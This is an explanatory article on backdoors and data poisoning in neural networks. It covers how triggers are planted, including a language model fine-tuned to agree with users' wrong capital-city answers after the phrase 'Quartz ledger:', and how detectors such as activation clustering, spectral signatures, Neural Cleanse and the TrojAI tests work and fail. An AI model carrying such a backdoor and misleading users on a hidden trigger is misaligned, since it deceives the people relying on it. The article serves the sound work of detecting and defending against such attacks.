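# Detecting Tampered Weights and Poisoned Training Data in Large Neural Networks

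## What tampering and poisoning do to a model, and why its weights do not show it

A neural network is a computer program that computes with a long list of numbers, called weights, which it learns from examples. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of weights. Anyone who can change the weights, or add chosen examples to the training data, can make the network misbehave in situations they choose and behave normally otherwise. Since 2017, researchers have looked for ways to detect such attacks, preferably before the model is used. They have had partial success, and much of the difficulty comes from the nature of the weights.

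### How examples become weights

In the outline given by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a network consists of layers of simple processing nodes ("neurons"), and a weight is the strength of the connection between two of them. A node multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer:

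y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and f is a simple fixed function. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. Its last layer outputs a probability for each possible next token.

The weights start random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. Then it moves every weight a small step in that direction. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η sets the step size. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They call this stage pre-training and its product a base model.

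Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model better at reading radiological images or to teach it to answer in a certain manner. It takes far less computation than pre-training and barely changes the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that an ordinary, harmless fine-tune changed the weights of small language models by only 0.06 to 0.11 per cent of their overall size.

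Nobody writes down a rule during training. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers decide how the training works but not what specific behaviours it produces, and the result is a tangle of connections that people cannot easily understand. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

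In ordinary software, a hidden rule such as "if the input begins with these words, agree with whatever the user says" has to be written somewhere in the code. A reviewer might miss that line among a million others, but could check what it means and delete it without affecting the rest of the program. A network has no such line, only weights that scale the signals passing between neurons. If a weight in the sixth layer has the value 0.0132, the meaning of the signal it scales depends on the weights in the five layers below, and the signal's effect depends on all the layers above. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper about networks with deliberately few connections, notes that each neuron in the usual dense kind connects to thousands of others. The same weight may therefore play a small part in naming capitals, rhyming and adding up, and there is no correct value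 to check it against. Interpretability tools, which try to translate a network's internal activity into concepts people can follow, have so far recovered only parts of this meaning.

### Bad code, altered weights, poisoned data

An attacker can corrupt a model in three quite different ways, which people easily confuse when they hear that a model file "passed the scan."

*Malicious code in the model file* is the most familiar kind of tampering. In a post announcing a scanner for backdoored language models, Microsoft describes a model as a combination of weights and the code that turns them into answers, and notes that attackers can tamper with both. Some malicious files on public repositories exploit pickle, a format Python programs use to save data. Opening such a file runs whatever commands the attacker put there, so the damage happens as soon as the model is loaded. Malware scanners are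 the right tool for this attack, as is SafeTensors, a file format for weights that guards against it. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, points out that SafeTensors does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. A malware scanner can't detect behaviour stored in the weights either, because the weights are only numbers and contain no code to recognise. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but poisoned models call for new approaches.

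*Weight tampering* means changing a trained model's weights without authorisation. The attacker may edit selected weights, train the model further, or alter a stored copy. The attacker needs only write access to a copy and a way to distribute it, such as uploading it to a public repository under a plausible name. The same survey cites work that removed the safety training from an open model for less than $200.

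In *data poisoning*, the attacker places chosen examples where a developer will collect them, and the developer then trains the planted behaviour into the model without the attacker altering it directly. Developers of large models scrape text from a very wide range of sources, so an attacker has many places to plant examples. Vassilev and colleagues add that the later stages of training can also be poisoned, because developers may gather instructions and ratings from large numbers of people. The developer of a poisoned model may know as little about the planted behaviour as the customers do.

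The terminology is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks that directly modify a trained model, whereas Microsoft uses it for hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training. The cases also overlap, because somebody can tamper with a public model's weights by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples and then upload the result. For a defender, the important difference is whether a clean version of the model ever existed. After tampering, a clean original still exists somewhere, and a comparison with it would show the change, but a model poisoned during its original training has no clean version to compare it with.

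### The capital-city model

Most of this research is about detecting *backdoors*, which are planted behaviours that appear only under a condition the attacker chose. Khilar built a harmless backdoor that shows all the parts.

Khilar fine-tuned a small open language model on 171 questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer when they ask a question. Someone who wants to know the capital of Peru, for example, may add that it is probably Quito. The fine-tuning taught the model to reply "Lima" regardless. In the poisoned version of the training data, one example in eight began with "Quartz ledger:", and the desired answer in those examples was whatever the user had suggested. After training on this version, the model corrects a user who suggests Quito, but agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

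The phrase is the *trigger*, and the model's agreement with a wrong answer is the *payload*. Khilar also trained the model on decoys, which are phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. A detector that only checked whether an opening phrase was special would therefore identify the wrong one.

The *attack success rate* of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. *Clean accuracy* is performance on inputs without the trigger, here the share of 96 ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 for these models, and a well-made backdoor does not change it. An attacker needs both a high attack success rate and intact clean accuracy, because the owner would soon complain if clean accuracy were ruined. Most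 buyers would first test how often the model is right, but a poisoned model with intact clean accuracy scores the same on that test as a clean one.

### Why nobody can find the phrase by guessing

The obvious remedy is to try phrases until one works. The example model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Suppose a tester can try 1,000 phrases a second.

- Single tokens: 49 seconds for all of them.
- Phrases of two tokens: 49,152² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁹, or 28 days.
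- Phrases of three tokens: 49,152³ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴, or about 3,800 years.

"Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long (the model splits it into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon), and testing every phrase of that length would take roughly 185 million years. With the largest vocabulary among Khilar's models, 151,665 tokens, testing even every three-token phrase would take about 110,000 years. On average, the tester would find the phrase in half the time, which is still impractical.

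These figures understate the work required because they count only one prompt per candidate phrase. The honest model gets about 12 per cent of its answers wrong anyway, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that a phrase is the trigger, and the tester needs a batch of prompts for each promising phrase. Those prompts must also suggest an answer, because the payload makes the model agree with the user's suggestion. A tester who types "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" has found the trigger but cannot tell from the response.

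In another respect, the figures overstate how hard the search is. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the payload, and that in some models a single token of the original phrase is enough. When one token is enough, the search takes minutes instead of millennia. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a search of about this size in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detectors. They inserted each of some 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The search required about 3.6 million prompts, which is large but feasible, and it identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

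However, Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger into the pool themselves, and they inserted the candidates at the position the attacker had used in training. Their result is good evidence that a tester who tries the trigger will recognise it, but much weaker evidence that a tester would ever find a trigger of several tokens. Some triggers are not specific phrases but styles or topics. One group of their models responds to Generation Z slang, and another turns hostile whenever a certain famous person comes up, whatever the wording. The number of possible token combinations is a poor guide to how long a tester would take to think of such triggers. Blind guessing is therefore hopeless except for the shortest triggers, and any practical search needs a hint about where to look, from the model's internal activity, weights or training data.

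### What the defender holds

Whether the person checking the model has a hint depends on what they can access. Papers in this field differ on this more than on almost anything else.

| What the defender holds | Who usually holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A customer of a model behind a paid service | Typing prompts and reading the answers |
| Weights | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes | Watching internal activity, steering a search by it, analysing the numbers themselves |
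| A reference model | Someone checking a fine-tune of a public base model | Subtracting one set of weights from the other, so that only the changes remain |
| Training data | The developer, or a company that fine-tunes on data from outside | Looking for the planted examples and retraining without them |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | An auditor with a definite worry | Scoring each trial by whether the behaviour appeared |

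*Black-box* access usually means seeing only a model's outputs, and *white-box* access means also seeing its weights and internal activity, but some authors use the terms differently. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses "white-box" only for a defender who also has the training data and controls the training process, and "grey-box" for one who has the weights but not the training data. It also assumes that every defender has a set of trustworthy clean examples, an assumption that is easy to overlook and not always true.

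*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a defender who trains the model, and so has the data and the training algorithm, from one who receives a finished model and has only its parameters (roughly, its weights). *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a still weaker defender, who has downloaded a model from a repository such as Hugging Face but can only send inputs and read outputs. This is a little odd, since anyone who has downloaded a model has its weights on disk. Presumably the assumption reflects the skill and equipment needed to make use of the weights, which most downloaders do seem to lack. They also lack the training data and, typically, the original weights to compare against.

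The sharpest disagreement is over whether to assume that the defender has a reference model. Hughes and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. They consider an employee of an AI company, or an outside auditor, who must check a model when the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data and no clean version of the model exists. This defender has only the weights and knowledge of which behaviour to worry about. Khilar instead assumes an auditor who has the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base, but does not know what behaviour to expect or whether there is a backdoor at all.

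Both situations occur. When a stranger uploads a fine-tune of a well-known open model, the auditor can usually download the base model and subtract its weights from the fine-tune's. But the auditor then has to trust the base, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share, including any backdoor that was already in the base. For a model poisoned during its first training, Hughes and colleagues' account is more accurate.

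Knowing which behaviour to look for matters just as much, and is harder to guarantee. A tester worried about flattery will ask the capital-city model the right questions, but one worried about insults could type "Quartz ledger:" repeatedly and get only polite wrong answers. Microsoft holds that a useful detector must assume nothing about either the trigger or the payload. That standard is right for someone scanning thousands of strangers' models, but perhaps needlessly strict for an auditor with one specific suspicion. A detection rate means little until one knows which rows of the table the defender had.

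### Is it the right file, and is the file any good?

Someone checking whether a model is safe to use usually wants to know whether the file is the one the developer released, and whether that release is free of planted behaviour.

Checking whether a model file has changed since the developer released it requires no understanding of neural networks. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one weight changes. The user recomputes the hash and compares the two. A digital signature adds proof of who published the hash. A match rules out tampering between the developer and the user, but a mismatch does not prove an attack, because a harmless conversion to another file format also changes the hash. The check is simple, but few people are in a position to make it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that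 Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but that adoption remains limited and no standard procedure exists across platforms.

Detecting planted behaviour is the hard problem, and a matching hash does not help with it. If the developer trained on poisoned data, or an employee altered the weights before release, the poisoned model is the one the developer released, so its hash will match. If Khilar had published the capital-city model with its hash, everyone who downloaded it could have confirmed that their copy was exact, and "Quartz ledger:" would still have triggered the planted behaviour in every copy.

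## The first planted triggers and the first detectors, 2017 to 2019

Research on backdoors in deep neural networks began with image classifiers, which take a picture and output one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a customer risks by paying someone else to train such a network, or by downloading one that a stranger has trained. They assumed that the customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on a validation set, a collection of labelled images not used in training.

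### The stop sign and the Post-it note

Gu and colleagues started with a standard network that reads handwritten digits correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. They added copies of some training images with a trigger, one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and a wrong label, then trained the network on the enlarged set. They did this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The attack success rate was at least 99.9 per cent for every pair, while the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and fell for some pairs. In an "all-to-all" version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up in more than 99 per cent of triggered images.

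Attackers have little reason to target a digit reader, so the researchers next used American traffic signs, with 8,612 photographs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, intended to make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
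| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

The validation set revealed none of this because it contained only clean images. The one clue, hidden by the averages, was that the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the untampered network. A customer with an untampered network for comparison might have questioned the gap, but a customer without one would have seen a classifier that was a bit weak on speed limits.

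Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on American traffic signs, with a trigger that caused random misreadings, and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might. On clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 per cent, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent for a network retrained from an original without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the other network.

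When Gu and colleagues looked inside the traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. This side result was probably the most useful finding for the people who later built detectors, because it showed that the backdoor left a trace inside the network that the usual tests did not check for.

### Splitting each label in two

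A defender who has the training set can look for that trace example by example. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned image and an honest one may get the same label for different reasons. A speed-limit sign gets its label because it has the features of a speed-limit sign, whereas a poisoned stop sign gets the same label because it has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. The difference should show in the *activations*, the numbers that the neurons output while the network processes an image. Their method, activation clustering, has five steps:

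1. Train the network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last layer before the output.
3. Sort these records by label, and handle each label separately.
4. Compress each record to ten numbers, because distances are a poor guide to similarity when every point has thousands of coordinates.
5. Split the records into two groups with *k-means*, a procedure that picks two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the groups settle.

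K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean label, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Of the three methods Chen and colleagues tried, the most reliable was to retrain the network without the suspect group and then use the new network to classify that group. If most of the images get their given label back, the group is probably clean, but if most get some other label, the attacker probably took the images from that class. They divided the number of images that got their given label by the number that got the other label, and treated the group as poison if the ratio was below 1. In their tests, the poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less and the clean ones 3.54 or more.

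The methods that took less computation gave less clear results. One compares the sizes of the two groups, since poison should form a small group and clean data should split roughly in half. But some clean labels split 30 to 70, and a heavily poisoned class of warning signs split 29 to 71. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the points lie to their own group than to the other one. Clean labels scored up to 0.11, while two of the ten poisoned labels scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

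When a tenth of each digit's images were poisoned, the method put 99.97 per cent of images in the right group, compared with 58.6 per cent for the same clustering on raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a classifier of film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method separated every poisoned review from the clean ones. The most typical words of the smaller group included "good", "fun" and the signature, even though its reviews were labelled negative.

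All these attacks used a lot of poisoned data. On the traffic-sign data, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor when they poisoned 10 per cent or less of the target class.

### The direction of greatest spread

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also examined the activations label by label, but replaced the clustering with a method from robust statistics, which deals with corrupted data.

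Take the n training examples that carry one label. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of activations that a late layer produces for example xᵢ, and let R̄ be the average of these lists. The *covariance matrix* records how far the activations vary around that average and which of them vary together:

C = (1/n) · Σᵢ (R(xᵢ) − R̄)(R(xᵢ) − R̄)ᵀ

If each example is a point in space, the points form a cloud, and the cloud is longer in some directions than in others. The direction in which it is longest is the top eigenvector of C, written v. The same v is the top singular vector of the table whose rows are the centred lists R(xᵢ) − R̄, which is how Tran and colleagues compute it. Each example then gets an *outlier score*, the square of its distance from the average along v:

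τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Poisoned examples should get high scores because they help to determine v. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and let Δ be the gap between the average honest point and the average poisoned one. The covariance matrix is then a sum of three terms:

C = (1 − ε)·C_honest + ε·C_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)·ΔΔᵀ

The last term stretches the cloud along the line between the two averages. If the averages are far enough apart, the cloud is longest along that line, and v points roughly the same way. In one experiment, adding poisoned car pictures to the cat pictures raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

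Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two populations if the squared gap between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the fraction of poisoned examples and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. The proof requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5 per cent poison, and about 24σ apart with 1 per cent. They call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. The dependence on ε matters more, because the proof covers a small fraction of poison only if the poisoned examples are very different from the clean ones.

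The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every label and retrains the network from scratch. The number removed from each label is 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. When they added 250 poisoned images to one label, the procedure usually removed nearly all of them, but 57 remained in the worst case they list. In their main results, the attack success rate after retraining was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake.

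Discarding 375 images to catch 250 poisoned ones means losing at least 125 clean ones, and the nine clean labels also lose 375 each. That loss is minor for a developer who mainly wants a safe model. But the defender has to guess the amount of poison beforehand and can't tell from the procedure whether there was any. Spectral signatures are therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset than to deciding whether it was attacked.

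### Rebuilding the trigger from the model

The customers that Gu and colleagues had in mind have the network and perhaps a few thousand clean images, but not the training set. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, showed that this can be enough to detect a backdoor. The method it introduced, *trigger inversion*, uses a model's responses to find an input that activates its backdoor.

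"Neural Cleanse" (2019) looks for backdoors by measuring how much images must change before a classifier assigns them a given label. In a clean digit classifier, getting images of all the other digits classified as a 4 takes large changes. If the network has a backdoor that leads to 4, a small patch is enough, whatever the image shows. The defender therefore computes the smallest patch that sends all images to each label and checks whether any patch is unusually small compared with the others.

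A patch consists of a pattern Δ (the colours to paint; this Δ has nothing to do with the gap above) and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, where it is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a suspected target label y, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

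ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the patched image, ℓ is large when that output differs from y, and |m| is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it so that the patch still worked on more than 99 per cent of the images. The search uses the same kind of small steps as training does, except that the weights stay fixed and the steps change the patch.

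The result is one patch size per label. To decide whether the smallest is abnormal, Wang and colleagues used the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). The defender takes the median of the sizes, then each size's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances. An extreme value hardly affects a median, so the infected label cannot hide itself by inflating the yardstick. The anomaly index of a label is

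|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the measure of spread comparable to a standard deviation when the patch sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

Suppose a defender examines a digit classifier and gets the following patch sizes. The numbers are invented.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
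|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 62 | 48 | 71 | 66 | 14 | 59 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 64 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 49 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Sorted, the sizes are 14, 48, 55, 59, 62, 64, 66, 68, 71 and 75, so the median is 63. The distances from the median, also sorted, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 8, 12, 15 and 49, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 9.64. Label 4 scores 49 / 9.64 ≈ 5.1, far above the threshold. Label 1 has the second-smallest patch but scores only 1.6. The defender concludes that the network has a backdoor leading to label 4, and already has a patch that activates it.

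Wang and colleagues ran the test on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts, which recognised digits, German traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The test was less precise at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In one face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label but also wrongly flagged 23 others.

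The patch that the search finds can differ from the attacker's trigger. In the networks that Wang and colleagues had poisoned by the BadNets recipe, it appeared in the same corner as the original white square and was usually a little smaller. In two face recognisers from another research group, it appeared in a different place and was six to eleven times smaller than the original. The patches still activated the backdoor in both cases, which is enough for detection, but a defender who searches incoming pictures for the recovered patch may miss the attacker's trigger.

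### How the detectors have fared since

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need poisoned examples to produce clearly different activations from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that they may not when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an attack against which spectral signatures found no poisoned images in most of the cases tried, even though the defender knew which label to examine. The silhouette score also did badly in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where the scores of clean and triggered sets of images overlapped and many clean sets scored higher than the triggered ones. That test is somewhat unfair to activation clustering, because the triggers were weaknesses that the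 researchers had found in ordinary networks. Nobody had trained the networks to respond to them, so there was less reason to expect a separate cluster.

Neural Cleanse instead assumes that one small, fixed patch works on nearly every picture and leads to one label. It also assumes that most labels are free of backdoors, because otherwise the median would come from infected labels. The all-to-all attack from *BadNets* already violates these conditions. Its trigger turns a 3 into a 4 but a 4 into a 5, so the search cannot find a small patch that sends every digit to the same label. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) confirmed this failure in a comparison of five defences, none of which worked on every backdoor tested. Neural Cleanse succeeded on three backdoors, but in two cases only after the testers had given it the target label. One of the three was a Post-it note with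 a single target, the situation Neural Cleanse was designed for. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), add that trigger inversion misses backdoors that respond to a change of style across the whole image, which no small patch can reproduce.

Some of the reported failures may be due to testers' mistakes rather than the method, since the notes accompanying the published code for *Neural Cleanse* mention several cases in which a wrong configuration led to poor detection. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), most trigger-inversion methods for images still build on Neural Cleanse. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes one of them, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which looks for individual neurons with an abnormal influence on the output and then reconstructs a trigger that activates them.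 *One-pixel Signature* (2020) argues that ABS makes restrictive assumptions about how many neurons a backdoor involves and how the attacker planted it. The US government's TrojAI programme later tested detectors of this kind on a much larger scale.

Recent evidence is discouraging even for image classifiers. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, report that Neural Cleanse and ABS passed all six of their poisoned models as clean. They also report that preparing the smallest model took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor and lowered its accuracy on its original task by nearly four percentage points. The test was narrow, with six models and one set of small photographs, but researchers developed these detectors on photographs of that kind. Some newer detectors need no clean images. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested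 them on more than 30,000 models and found that they fail on most pre-trained ones, which gives users a false sense of security.

### Why text generation breaks the assumptions

All three methods go through the labels one at a time, and a classifier has a short list of labels. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total, which they cut to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising labels early. At the same speed, treating each of the 49,152 tokens in the capital-city model's vocabulary as a label would take more than eight days, and a language model runs much more slowly than the face recogniser. Even then, the scan would cover only single-token payloads, while there are about 8 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token replies.

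Even a complete list of replies would not help much, because the capital-city model's poisoned answer changes with the user's suggestion, so no single reply would stand out as unusually easy to reach. Neural Cleanse is similarly hard to apply to any network that does not output labels. *BadEncoder* (2021) notes that Neural Cleanse cannot be applied directly to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use.

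The mask has no obvious counterpart in text. In an image, a pixel can be 30 per cent sticker and 70 per cent stop sign, and the search relies on such blends to find which direction to move in. A token such as "Qu" is either in a prompt or not, so later methods that search for triggers by running a language model have had to find ways around this. Some triggers also have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues' trigger of Generation Z slang is closer to a change of image style than to a sticker.

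Activation clustering and spectral signatures sort training examples by label, and ordinary text has no labels. Both methods work on text classification, as with the film reviews, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still applies spectral signatures, label by label, to models that process program code. If a defender put all of a chatbot's training texts under one label, the direction of greatest spread would more likely separate French from English, or recipes from court rulings, than poisoned texts from honest ones. Tran and colleagues' method still found the poison when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" label, but cats and dogs differ far less than the texts in a chatbot's training data.

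## The TrojAI programme's test of detectors, 2019 to 2026

The researchers who tested Neural Cleanse used a dozen networks and knew which ones had backdoors. In February 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a much larger trial in which the people building detectors would not know which networks had backdoors. The programme started in 2020 and gained a second phase in 2022. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 trained networks, about half of them with a backdoor, and the attempts of contracted research teams to identify the ones that had one.

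### Finished models and hidden answers

IARPA wanted software that could check a finished AI model quickly and accurately before deployment. The teams were therefore given the model but not its training data, which is also the position of most people who buy or download one. Methods that look for poisoned examples in a dataset, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, were outside the programme's initial scope, although some teams explored them a little. TrojAI's results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a developer could catch poisoned data before training.

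The standards institute NIST ran the tests in rounds. For each detection round, it prepared clean and backdoored models and usually split them into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set with labels showing which models had backdoors, and withheld the other sets. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on the withheld models using machines without internet access. Each detector returned a probability that a given model contained a backdoor, and NIST posted the detectors' scores on a public leaderboard. Researchers outside the programme could also submit detectors.

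The teams did not receive the test models, because IARPA wanted an automatic tool and a researcher with access could have examined a suspicious model by hand. Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every twelve hours. A patient team might have used these submissions to tune its detector to the test set by trial and error, so NIST also had a holdout set.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that judge the tone of a text, answer questions or summarise, then object detectors (which mark and name the things in a photograph), malware detectors, and agents that learn by reward. One agent crossed a small grid to a green square and avoided lava, but walked into the lava if its view contained the trigger. Rounds on large language models followed in 2024, with models of up to nine billion weights. To encourage more general detectors, NIST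 reduced the number of models supplied for training them over time, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first large-language-model round.

### Two ways to keep score

NIST first ranked detectors by *cross-entropy*. If a detector gives a model probability p of having a backdoor, its penalty is −ln p when the model has one and −ln(1 − p) when it does not, and its score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. For a clean model, it is 2.3 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.99, and infinite at p = 1. Teams soon learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1, and they spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities that they could have spent improving detection.

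NIST later switched to the *area under the curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of backdoored models that a detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.00.

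Even when a detector has a high AUC, how far a buyer can trust its alarms depends on how common backdoors are among the models it scans. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In NIST's rounds, where about half the models had backdoors, nine alarms in ten would be right. If one model in a thousand on a public repository had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right.

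### Learning what a poisoned model's weights look like

*Weight analysis* searches a model's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model. The TrojAI teams treated it as an ordinary classification problem in which each example is a whole network, so they needed a set of models already labelled clean or backdoored.

A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) described each model by summary statistics of its weights. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, its program computed the smallest and largest weight, the average, the spread and similar statistics, as well as *singular values*, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team trained a standard classifier on the statistics from the labelled models, then applied it to those from the suspect model.

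A backdoor might show up in the weights of an image classifier's last layer, which has one row for each label. When the trigger is present, the backdoor has to send pictures of anything to the target label, so the target's row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows do. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that the target's row had a higher average weight than the other rows in backdoored TrojAI models. This holds when the layer before it outputs no negative numbers, as in most common designs.

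Reese and colleagues describe a simple check based on this observation. The defender adds up each row, then divides the gap between the two largest sums by the gap between the largest and the smallest. For example, invented sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.1 give 2.5 / 3.0 ≈ 0.83. A value near 1 means that one label's sum is far above the others. The threshold for suspicion varies with the type of network, and labelled models help to set it.

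Another TrojAI method uses the weights themselves. It subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of each labelled model, rescales the differences, and ranks the weights by how well each one alone separates clean models from backdoored ones. It keeps the best 1,000 and fits a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is backdoored. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering and from 0.99 to 0.97 on image classification.

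This method depends on each weight position having the same role in every model. Two networks that started from different random weights may learn the same task with their neurons in a different order, in which case the comparison fails. Sorting the weights within each block by size makes the comparison independent of neuron order. On models from a separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for those that read traffic signs. But sorting also discards the positions, which are useful when all the models descend from one pre-trained network. In one comparison of such models, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, although the scores for that round as a whole hardly changed.

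The table gives the AUC of both approaches, next to the best result Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. Trigger inversion is the search for an input that activates the backdoor. A dash means they list no score for that method.

| Round | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear classifier with reference | Best listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
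| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agent avoiding lava, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Agent avoiding randomly placed lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
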